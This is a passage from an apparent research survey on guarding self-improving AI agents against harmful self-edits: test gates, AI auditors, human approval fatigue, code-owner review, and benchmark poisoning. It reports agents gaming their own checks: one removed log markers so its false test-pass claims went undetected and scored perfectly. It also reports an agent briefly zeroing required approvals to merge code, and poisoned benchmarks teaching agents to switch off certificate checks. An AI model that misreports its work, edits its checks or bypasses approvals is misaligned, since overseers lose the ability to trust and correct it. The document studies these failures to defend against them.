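Saving and restoring the affected parts works better where the system can do it. Such snapshots undid all 300 changes after later edits to other parts of the harness, while EvoUndo undid 243. After later edits to the same part, snapshots undid 159 and EvoUndo undid 131. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where exact snapshots are unavailable, but they haven't shown that it does better there. EvoUndo also doesn't cover effects outside the harness, such as deleted database rows, so the change to `allow` would pass easily.

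### Who controls the tests

All these gates lose their value if the agent can influence its own tests. In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests for each skill from the skill's past successes and failures, and kept the tests fixed while the agent revised the skill. These tests let through 9% of harmful revisions, compared with 24% when the system could see the revision while writing the tests.

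 A new skill has no history, however, so it enters the library untested and gets its tests later.

*Small but Mighty* (2026) describes a version for harness code that needs less computation. It generates tests once from the unmodified code and rejects any revision that fails a test the original passed. Each decision takes 3.5 seconds and needs no language model, so it is practical to check every rewrite. But such tests can require details of the old behaviour to stay the same, so they may reject intended improvements as well as accidental changes.

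Some systems give the agent more influence over the tests. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets the agent edit its local evaluator, but only when that evaluator disagrees with the real-world one. In Sengupta's live runs, a model wrote the tests from the bug report, so whoever writes the report can influence the tests.

Few of the studies include anyone trying to defeat the gate:

| Study | Source of the tests | Adversary |
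|---|---|---|
| Tayebati and colleagues | The agent's saved sessions, with automatic scores | None; they assume a non-adversarial agent |
| Akhtyamov | Past cases, labelled by a rule that people write | None |
| Sengupta | Tests that a model writes from the bug report | None |
| Sah and colleagues | Generated starting states | None, apart from the incomplete lists |
| Yi and colleagues | Tests that a model writes from a skill's history | Adversarial faults in a separate stress test |

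Two other projects include attacks in their test cases. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) searches for prompt injections that defeat harnesses that have so far been capable and secure, then uses the successful attacks to improve the harness. *SHE* (2026) also measures how often attacks succeed. It reports that updates to some existing defences can reduce successful attacks but make the agent less safe in ordinary use or less useful under attack. These tests show whether a changed harness resists outside attackers, but not whether the gate would catch a change that an attacker had designed to pass it.

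Such a change is much harder to catch than an accident. If an accidental fault affects 10% of situations, a gate that draws two protected cases at random will miss it 81% of the time (0.9²), while a gate that draws 29 will miss it less than 5% of the time. But as with Zhou's replay tests, more cases don't help against an attacker who makes the harm depend on something absent from all of them. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) cites such an attack, in which a skill learns a hidden trigger and still performs normally on ordinary tasks.

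An agent can also cheat even when no attacker is involved. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from its harness, or get an answer directly during evaluation instead of doing the task. One of its safeguards scans the test runs for such cheating, and runs in a part of the system that the agent can't modify. The paper also recommends that someone review the evolved code before use.

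## How well reviewers find harmful changes

A change that cheats on its tests can pass an admission gate, so someone also has to read the code. Reviewers can miss harmful edits or flag harmless ones. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, measured both errors for language models, then used one of the models to search the released runs of five agent systems. The evidence on human reviewers comes from studies of software teams and is mostly discouraging.

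### An edit that sets the score to 1.0

The paper opens with a self-improving agent that makes a long change to its harness. Nearly all of it is harmless, but two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The new version may solve no more tasks than the old one, yet its record shows a perfect score, so the improvement loop will probably keep it.

Wang and colleagues call this harness tampering. They judge an edit only by comparing the code before and after it, so an honest mistake counts too. They label each case with the part of the loop it affects (execution, evaluation, selection, recording or propagation to later versions) and with the obligation it breaks, out of seven. Overwriting the score affects recording and breaks the obligation that a record match what it represents.

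Real harness changes have no reliable labels, so the researchers planted edits they knew to be harmful or harmless. They took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of edits for each. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and seem to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. For example, the harmless partner of the 1.0 edit could save the true score in a new format.

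The models then did two tasks, classification (1,765 samples) and localisation (1,801 samples). In classification, the model sees the whole change, the old code and the line numbers of one passage, and decides whether that passage is tampering. In the 1.0 example, it is given the numbers of the two lines. In localisation, the model gets no line numbers and has to find any tampering itself.

| Auditor | Passages classified correctly | Harmful edits located | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the localisation run |
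|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | None |

Luna did almost as well as Opus 5 when it was told where to look, but it found fewer harmful edits without that help. The trained Qwen model located many harmful edits mainly because it flagged nearly everything. Explaining the problem was harder than spotting it. In the classification task, no auditor named the right obligation for more than 52.3% of the harmful passages.

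Reviewers may do worse than this on real changes. Sol wrote all the planted edits, while older models wrote much of the surrounding code. The pairing keeps an auditor from succeeding by flagging everything in Sol's style, but a difference in style could still help it find places to check. Sol was also asked to break a stated obligation, so the results may not apply to deliberately hidden code, or to attacks like the poisoned change that got past a review committee.

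The false-positive rate is also incomplete, since it covers only the planted harmless edits. If an auditor flagged a line of the original code, the researchers couldn't count this as an error, because nobody knew whether the line was harmful.

### Findings in released runs

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the audit of real runs because it was cheap and fairly accurate. Luna examined one iteration at a time, meaning all the edits that a system made in one round of self-improvement. The last column of the table is calculated from Luna's false-positive rate, as explained below.

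| System | What it changes | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits per iteration that could produce this share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for new agents | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | Agents and the program that improves them | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | Research workspaces, but not its own harness | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
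| AFlow | Workflows of model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

These shares look alarming, but an iteration can contain many edits, and each gives Luna another chance to raise a false alarm. Suppose an iteration has ten harmless edits and Luna flags each with an independent probability of 6.3%. The chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^{10} \approx 48\%$$

The last column gives the number of harmless edits per iteration at which false alarms alone would produce each system's figure. That number is about 15 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.1% and only three for AFlow's figure.

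The actual false-alarm rate could be lower, because ordinary edits are probably easier to judge than harmless edits written to be paired with harmful ones. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted harmful edits, so it may have missed real ones too.

Independent false alarms don't explain the ADAS figures well. If they averaged 1.12 per iteration, about a third of the iterations would have no finding, but only 15% had none. Something seems to recur from one iteration to the next, perhaps a real flaw that each new agent repeats or a harmless pattern that Luna wrongly flags every time. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand, but the published shares count all of them.

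As with alarms about changed files, the share of findings that are correct depends on how common harmful edits are. If one edit in twenty were harmful, about 38% of Luna's findings would be correct, given its error rates. About 87% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's findings would be correct, but it would miss three-quarters of the harmful edits. Luna and Sol are better choices for a team that wants to catch as many harmful edits as possible. An auditor that raises few false alarms, like Gemini, would have given stronger evidence that tampering occurs in every one of these systems.

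In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the audit also traced some findings from the first ten iterations through to the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The best final agents carried an average of 5.2 and 3.5 findings respectively, compared with 0.3 for AFlow. This doesn't establish that tampering helped those versions win, since harmless early code and code that Luna flagged by mistake survive in the same way. But if an early finding is real, every later score in that line may depend on it, and a review of only the newest change would miss it.

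### An agent removes the markers that expose false claims

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) confirmed one case themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a side experiment in which the system tried to fix a fault in its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

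To detect imitated tool calls, the harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated a call tended to copy the markers too, so a checking program looked for them in the model's own text. The team scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2 on three coding tasks.

One version reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications. It had stopped the harness from writing the markers, although its instructions prohibited changing them. The model still made false claims, but it had no markers to copy into them, so the checker found nothing. The best version that the team describes as honest scored 1.67.

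Zhang and colleagues hid the checking program from the agent during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see it. Hiding the program wasn't enough to prevent cheating, because the agent could still edit the file containing the code that produced the program's evidence.

The published code change replaces the markers with a tidier data structure and includes the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for would see an ordinary clean-up and could easily approve it. The case is good evidence that the selection process rewarded the result, but weak evidence that the model intended to deceive, because a model that was simply tidying the code could have written the same comment.

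### How often people approve without looking

Unlike an auditor with one change to study, a person who approves agent actions all day can see so many requests that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. The article also describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

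Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published the comparison to justify making the classifier the default. It gives no false-positive rate for either the classifier or the testers, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. That doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, though, because the environment was the same throughout.

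People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

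Of the respondents, 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. This would help with a prompt that proposes changing `ask` to `allow` if the developer recognises it as a request for higher privileges, but it might look like any other file edit. Such changes are also common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had added a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

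Better approval prompts could help reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, with some reports in both groups. Prompts typically show the command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

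Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but 3% of permission prompts. Many of those plan rejections may be about the approach rather than safety, but they show that people reject more requests when the requests are rarer and describe something they can judge. For changes to self-state, this favours the separate update step that Chen and colleagues suggest over a prompt for each write.

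### Review of agents' pull requests

Software teams usually review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can comment on before someone merges them into the shared code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to public projects and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers and 10.1% had only human ones.

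Part of this reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 71.1% of the agents' pull requests got a review, compared with 65.5% of the people's. A person took part in reviewing about the same share of each, 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

On agents' pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were commands to a coding agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Duma and colleagues count all other comments as human review, except commands to automated tools, so even "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) count. The participation rate is therefore an upper limit on how often anyone evaluated the code.

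Other studies suggest that reviewers do adjust to risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review has been falling. Among projects that merge some without review, the rate was 69% for tests, 41% for restructured code and 25% for bug fixes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related changes take longer to review and are less likely to be merged, even after accounting for their size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that an analysis of 278,790 review conversations found 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

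Reviewers take this extra care only if they recognise the risk. The edit that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers looked like restructured code, which projects often merge without reading.

### Large changes and one-word changes

Reviewers find fewer defects in large changes, according to earlier studies summarised in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). The same paper repeats the common advice to review no more than 200 lines an hour.

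Agents make that pace hard to keep. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied twelve weeks of pull requests at Bashi AI, a financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. On one afternoon, an engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written comment. Together they changed 1,325 lines in 56 files, which would take more than six and a half hours to read at 200 lines an hour. The engineer may have read some of the code earlier. One of the company's two engineers also said that review agents read the changes and draft the comments, which the engineer then checks. The platform's records don't show how much a person read.

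*Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that very large pull requests are vulnerable because reviewers' attention is spread too thin, but that very small ones are not necessarily the safest. A small change may lack the context a reviewer needs, and the one-word change from `ask` to `allow` is an extreme case.

Both engineers at Bashi AI said review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines, such as real data or boundary values. One said review added little when they read only the changed lines, "like a model would".

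### Changes to instruction files

Reviewers scrutinize instruction files even less than code. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` in popular projects. Only 792 (27.6%) received a comment that evaluated the instruction change. The sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author, so the share among all such changes is probably lower.

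The size of a pull request also affects whether reviewers notice changes to instructions. In 69% of cases, the instruction file was submitted with other files, typically four. In 949 pull requests, reviewers commented on something else but not on the instructions.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether AI reviewers could find 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. They ran three coding agents on the same changes, with access to the full project. OpenCode found 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. No agent found more than one of the 38 security concerns.

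This result can't be compared directly with the 90% accuracy in the tampering study because the tasks were very different. In the tampering study, Opus 5 had to say whether a marked passage broke one of a known set of obligations. The agents in Yang's test did an open-ended review and got credit only for points that a person had also raised, even if their other concerns were valid. About a third of the points people raised were about something missing from the file, which often takes knowledge of the project to notice. The models in Yang's test were also older, but this probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

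The comparison suggests that a team should ask an AI reviewer narrow questions, such as whether a change weakens an approval rule or alters how the harness records results. People would still have to judge whether a new instruction is true and necessary. One human reviewer in the sample objected to a rule that allowed all `cat` commands, because Claude might use one to read a file of secrets and send the contents to the model. An AI reviewer asked specifically about permissions might also have caught this.

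An AI reviewer also needs protection from the file it reviews. Yang and colleagues report that in several cases the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to check. Running the reviewer outside the project folder, and giving it the changed file only as text to examine, would reduce this risk.

### What mandatory owner review adds

A team can require a particular person to approve any change to certain files. On GitHub, the team lists the files and their owners in a file named CODEOWNERS. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* explains that on a protected branch, an owner of each listed file must review a pull request before anyone can merge it. GitHub's *About code owners* adds that the list must be on the branch the change will be merged into. An agent therefore can't avoid an owner's review just by editing the list in its own pull request, but it could try to get a change to the list merged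 first, so the list also needs an owner.

*Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found a CODEOWNERS file, which names the reviewers for particular files, in only 675 of the 10,000 most popular GitHub projects. Owners took part in only a moderate share of the pull requests that touched their files, so naming owners without requiring their review doesn't ensure that they review changes. But their reviewing increased when a project adopted the file, and they did more review work per pull request over the following year than before. The study measured review activity, which doesn't show whether owners caught more harmful changes. Its data end in October 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

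GitLab applies the rule to agent instructions in its own main project. Every change to the `.ai/` folder needs a dedicated review and approval from a person responsible for the AI harness. Pushing a new version of an owned file revokes the owner's approval of it. The project also generates some instructions automatically from its documentation each week, and a person must check them before they are merged. GitLab treats the prompt that controls this generation most strictly, because one mistake there could damage all the generated files.

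Owner review would help most with the neglect that Yang and colleagues found, because it would bring in someone whose job is to read the instruction file, even when that file is hidden among code changes. Owner review can't ensure that the owner reads carefully.

It also can't ensure that the owner is the one who approves. At Bashi AI, all 263 merges into the main branch in the last two weeks of the study, excluding those by an automated dependency updater, had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision for some of these approvals and left it to the agent for others, but kept no record of which was which. GitHub recorded them all as approvals by Manji, the technical lead.

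The same account could change the branch protection. Before the final two weeks, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the rule ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, letting only people change the protection, and requiring approval from a CODEOWNERS list that contains only people. Agents could still comment, but their approvals wouldn't count.

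Even a real approval can leave out a condition the reviewer set. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a wrong figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants a fix first should request changes and approve only once they are made.

For the invented company, the lead engineer should own `settings.json`, and the nightly job should load only the version on the protected branch. The approval request should also list every job that loads the file and each job's credentials. A program the agent can't edit should compile that list.

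## Poisoned improvement data and changes made by the approved route

A careful owner can reject a harmful change only if reading it shows the harm. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that leaves no trace in the source code. Self-improving agents are vulnerable to a related attack, in which the attacker supplies only the practice tasks, without changing the agent's files.

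### A compiler that restores its own back door

A compiler translates source code into an executable, the form that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes making two additions to a C compiler. The first made the compiler change Unix's `login` program while translating it, so that the resulting executable accepted a secret password for any account. Anyone reading the compiler's source would soon have noticed this addition. The second inserted both additions into the new compiler whenever the compiler translated its own source.

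The altered source had to go through the compiler only once. Thompson could then delete both additions from it, because the installed executable would put them into every compiler built from the clean source. Let *s* be the clean source, *c* an honest compiler built from it and *c*′ the corrupted one. Each reproduces itself:

$$\mathrm{compile}(s, c) = c, \qquad \mathrm{compile}(s, c') = c'$$

The source is the same in both cases, so reading it can't show which compiler is installed. Rebuilding the compiler with itself doesn't help either, because both compilers pass that test.

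### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, answers the attack with a second compiler, *c*_T, from a different origin. For a compiler built from its own source, the test has two steps:

$$c_1 = \mathrm{compile}(s, c_T), \qquad c_2 = \mathrm{compile}(s, c_1)$$

The tester then compares *c*₂ with the installed compiler, bit by bit. The intermediate *c*₁ will differ from the installed compiler, because two compilers rarely produce the same machine code. But if *c*_T works correctly, *c*₁ behaves as the source specifies, so it must translate the same source into the same output as an untampered installed compiler would. If the installed compiler contains Thompson's additions, the comparison fails.

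Wheeler proved that, under stated assumptions, a match means the source and the executable correspond. He tested the method on GCC, a widely used compiler, using a different compiler as *c*_T, and got an exact match. *c*_T can be slow, and it can contain malicious code as long as that code doesn't affect this compilation. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers to escape detection.

The compiler under test has to be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A match doesn't show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to review the source.

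That review has to include old versions. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds malicious code to one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. The next version's source is clean, but the corrupted compiler built it and may have passed the corruption on.

### Does the method work for agents?

A direct translation doesn't work. It would have a second, trusted agent rewrite the first one's harness and then compare the two results, but these would differ even if both agents were sound. For a compiler with random behaviour, Wheeler suggests fixing the random seed and the other inputs. A team might manage this with an open model on its own hardware, but it often can't with a hosted model, as Zhou's replay measurements showed.

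The team could instead compare the agents' behaviour by giving both the same tasks and counting how often each writes insecure code. This is a much weaker test than checking that two executables are identical, because it covers only the tasks and faults that someone thought to include. Identical executables behave alike on every input, given the same environment.

In one respect agents are easier to check than Thompson's compiler. Most of a harness is readable text that runs as written, so a change to it has no separate executable to hide in. (The model's weights are not readable, but the attack below leaves the model alone.)

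Poisoned data is a harder problem, because Wheeler's method compares two routes from the same source and does not check the source itself. In a self-improvement loop, the benchmark (a set of tasks with automatic scoring) plays a similar role to the source, because it largely determines what the agent becomes. If a second agent improves itself on the same bad benchmark, it may acquire the same fault, and comparing the two agents would then not reveal it.

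### A benchmark that only insecure code can pass

Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested such an attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. The agent, its harness and its model start out clean. The attacker controls only the benchmark, including its scoring, and might publish a new one or distribute an altered copy of a known one.

Their main benchmark concerns certificates, which a program checks to confirm that it has reached the real website. Each of its five tasks is to write a short function that fetches a web page. The test servers present self-signed certificates, which a proper check rejects, so a function can pass only by switching off the check. The clean version has the same tasks, but its servers present trusted certificates.

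The scoring never mentions certificates, and switching off the check can be legitimate for a company's internal servers. The attack depends on the agent turning this exception into a habit:

1. The agent writes safe code and fails.
2. The improvement process reads the logs and correctly finds that the certificate check caused the failures.
3. It adds a tool or a standing instruction that switches the check off.
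4. The new version scores higher, so the loop keeps it.
5. On an ordinary task with a valid certificate, the new version switches the check off anyway.

Roesner and Kohno tried this on three research systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced SICA, which mainly edited its coder's instructions in these tests. Hyperagents, from the paper of the same name (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), contains a "meta agent" that can rewrite both itself and the agent doing the tasks.

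SICA's selection rule shows why the fourth step happens. Leaving aside a penalty for running out of time, Robeyns and colleagues rank versions by

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{cost}}{\$10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{\text{time}}{300\,\text{s}}\right)\right)$$

where *p* is the benchmark score from 0 to 1. Nothing in the formula represents security.

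### Results in the three systems

After each evolution (a series of self-improvement rounds), Roesner and Kohno gave the resulting agent ten ordinary page-fetching tasks, three times each. They counted the solutions that switched off the certificate check:

| System | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
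| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in the only run | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not reported |

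SICA and Hyperagents needed no more than five rounds. One of SICA's new instructions told the coder to switch off the check "for self-signed certificates". The coder then also switched it off for public sites with valid certificates, and gave self-signed certificates as the reason. A reviewer who read only the instruction might have found it reasonable.

The attack worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after Roesner and Kohno changed the system's prompt. Its developers had written the original prompt to encourage general improvements and discourage tools for one kind of task, partly to prevent overfitting to benchmarks and apparently without security in mind. In preliminary tests with that prompt, the system never built the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno then removed the restriction and encouraged tools that generate reusable code. An attacker who controls only the benchmark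 couldn't make that change, so the Darwin Gödel Machine is better evidence for a defence than for the attack.

Even with the new prompt, two of the three models didn't write insecure code on ordinary tasks. One gpt-oss-120b run produced a tool that switched the check off by default, but the agent never used the tool. Sonnet 4.5 built tools that left the check on by default, although the attack succeeded against the same model in SICA and Hyperagents. The harness may explain this difference, but the researchers changed the harness and model together in too many cases to be sure.

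Comparing the behaviour of two models would have exposed the fault in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where the Qwen and Sonnet agents behaved differently, but not in SICA, where both models acquired it.

The contaminated agents also switched off the check in tasks that did not resemble the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno wrote five more tasks in which fetching a page was incidental, such as installing a package or downloading a user's picture. The contaminated Hyperagents agents switched off the check in all 15 attempts. The lowest figure for any contaminated agent was 10 of 15, in SICA, when only the web address showed that the connection needed a certificate. One contaminated agent switched off the check in a function named `secure_fetch`. The original agents never switched it off.

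Other faults spread less reliably. One benchmark supplied wrong keys for verifying signed login tokens, so the agent had to skip verification to pass. Afterwards, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine skipped it in 43 of 48 ordinary solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. A benchmark that required a hidden way to export all records mostly failed to spread that fault. It affected only the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, in one of two runs with Qwen, and 12 of 30 solutions. The agents tended to treat the export feature as specific to the tasks. Switching off a certificate check, by contrast, takes a standard piece of code that models can already write, and the resulting program works normally on ordinary sites.

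The rates look more certain than they are, because all 30 solutions in a run come from one evolved agent. The relevant measure of the attack is how many evolutions go wrong, and each combination has at most two evolutions. If the attack's true success rate were only 22% per evolution, it would still succeed in both evolutions about 5% of the time (0.22²).

Every task in the benchmark was also poisoned. In a larger set with one poisoned task in 50, passing that task would add only 0.01 to SICA's *U*. In Robeyns and colleagues' run, the score on 50 software tasks was 0.44, 0.27 and 0.53 in three consecutive versions, so such a gain might have little effect on selection. The failure would still appear in the logs and could prompt an edit. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a diluted attack would work.

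The models are also at least a generation old. Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025. Newer models might refuse the edit or limit it to the right cases, but they might also be better at finding whatever raises the score. The researchers know of no production code that these three systems have written.

### Why signatures and logs would look normal

Roesner and Kohno didn't test signatures or change logs. But the design of the attack implies that neither would show anything irregular, because the authorised process made every edit.

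As with the agent's authorised change to `allow`, every signature would verify and the hash chain would have no gap.

More detailed logs wouldn't change this. Zhang and colleagues log every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and score, and publish the logs for auditing. The logs of a poisoned run would contain failed tests, a correct diagnosis, a matching edit and a higher score, as would the logs of a genuine improvement.

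A digest would expose a poisoned copy of a known benchmark, because the copy's digest wouldn't match the original's. It wouldn't help if the attacker published the benchmark, because the poisoned version would then be the original and match its own digest.

In the successful attacks, the harness ended up with plain text or code for switching off certificate checks, which Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary security scanners to find easily. An attacker could look for a fault that scanners don't recognise, but models would also have to learn it readily. An admission gate that tests only whether programs work would probably miss both kinds of fault.

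### Reviewers that accepted the benchmark's logic

In SICA, a committee of three language models with different prompts reviews every proposed change to the agent. With Qwen, all three approved the certificate change and explicitly supported making it "universal and unconditional". They objected only to its complexity and the amount of testing.

With Sonnet 4.5, the model proposing the changes identified the problem on its own. It called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested switching off the check only under certain conditions. The committee asked just for simpler guidance, and the correction was never adopted.

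Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, also running on Qwen and instructed to veto anything that raised a security issue. In the first round, it approved the change despite noting that the change appeared to weaken security. Its stated reasons were that the change applied only to test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail there. The resulting agent wrote insecure code on half of the ordinary tasks.

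In the next round, the same reviewer objected that the proposal weakened security to improve benchmark results. The reviewer required the agent to try a checked connection first and use an unchecked one only if that failed. All the solutions after this round were safe. The rule is still poor, because an impostor's certificate also makes the checked connection fail, and the program would then connect without a check.

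This was a single experiment, so it doesn't establish how often such a reviewer would catch the problem. It does suggest a cause for the first mistake, since the reviewer's argument relied on knowing what the test environment would accept. A team could withhold the scores and the test setup from the reviewer and ask only whether the new instruction would be safe in normal use. Nobody seems to have tested this. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score.

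SICA also has an overseer, a language model that by default checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task. An agent that is learning to pass a poisoned benchmark is neither stuck nor off task. Robeyns and colleagues add that the agent can change SICA's oversight mechanisms as part of its self-improvement, so a later version could have a weaker overseer.

### Removing the habit

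Once the owner replaces a bad benchmark, further improvement might be expected to remove the fault. Roesner and Kohno tested this by taking one contaminated agent from each system and continuing its evolution on four different benchmarks. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 afterwards:

| Benchmark for the further rounds | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
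|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned one, for comparison | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written against this poison | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version had no effect because code without the check passes its tests just as well. Selection removes only what lowers the score.

The general security tests came from CWEval, an existing benchmark that scores both function and security. The researchers added a certificate task, which asked for a function to fetch data from an address supplied later and didn't mention security or HTTPS. Without those cues, the agent often didn't apply its bad instruction, and it passed the task about half the time. The results therefore gave little reason to change the agent, and it remained insecure on tasks that did contain the cues.

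Tests that imitated the poisoned tasks and penalised the fault worked much better, but they removed the cause completely only in Hyperagents. SICA kept the instruction but limited it to tasks that involve self-signed certificates. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine built a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one, which it still used in 8 of 30 solutions. The owner can write such tests only if they already know what the poison does and which words trigger it.

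Restoring the last version from before the poisoned benchmark should be more reliable, because the original agents were clean, but it would also discard any legitimate improvements made since.

### Recording the data behind each change

The history of a self-made change is therefore incomplete without the data that led to it. The record for each accepted version should contain at least:

- the benchmark's publisher and version, with digests of its tasks, hidden tests, reference solutions and test environment
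- the failures that prompted the change, and the scores before and after it
- everything the agent read while working on the tasks
- the same information for every ancestor of the version

The record should include the test environment because that is where the poison was. The clean and poisoned certificate benchmarks differ in what their servers present, so a digest of the task descriptions alone could be the same for both.

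A leak during the experiments shows why the record must cover what the agent actually read. In preliminary runs of Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 searched the project's Git history and found the hidden tests and reference solutions. Roesner and Kohno found the same leak in the Darwin Gödel Machine and closed it in both systems. Before the fix, the leak made the attack easier because the model could read the insecure reference solutions directly. A list of the files the agent was supposed to see would have omitted those solutions.

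An agent's ancestors matter because people reuse improved agents. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to grading mathematics. With their improvement procedure held fixed, the hyperagents produced graders that scored 0.63 after 50 rounds, while the untrained starting version stayed at 0. A team that adopts such an agent inherits the effects of benchmarks its members have never seen. Nobody has tested whether a habit learned from poisoned data carries over to a new task in the same way.

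The record also has to keep old benchmark versions. An attacker could poison a public benchmark for a month and then restore it, much as in Wheeler's pop-up attack. Anyone who checked the benchmark afterward would find it clean, but agents that had used it during that month might still be insecure.

None of this shows that a benchmark is safe. Someone still has to ask what an agent must do to pass it, and whether that would be acceptable elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues warn that their system will "faithfully optimize" for whatever incentives its benchmarks contain. Robeyns and colleagues suggest adding safety tests to the benchmark set, so that each version must pass them before creating the next. The results with CWEval suggest that such tests need to closely resemble the agent's real work, including the words used in ordinary requests.

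If a benchmark turns out to be poisoned, the record lets the owner find every version that descends from it, including copies in other projects. A ledger like Zhu and Wang's could then revoke them all at once.

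## Obfuscated changes and code generated at run time

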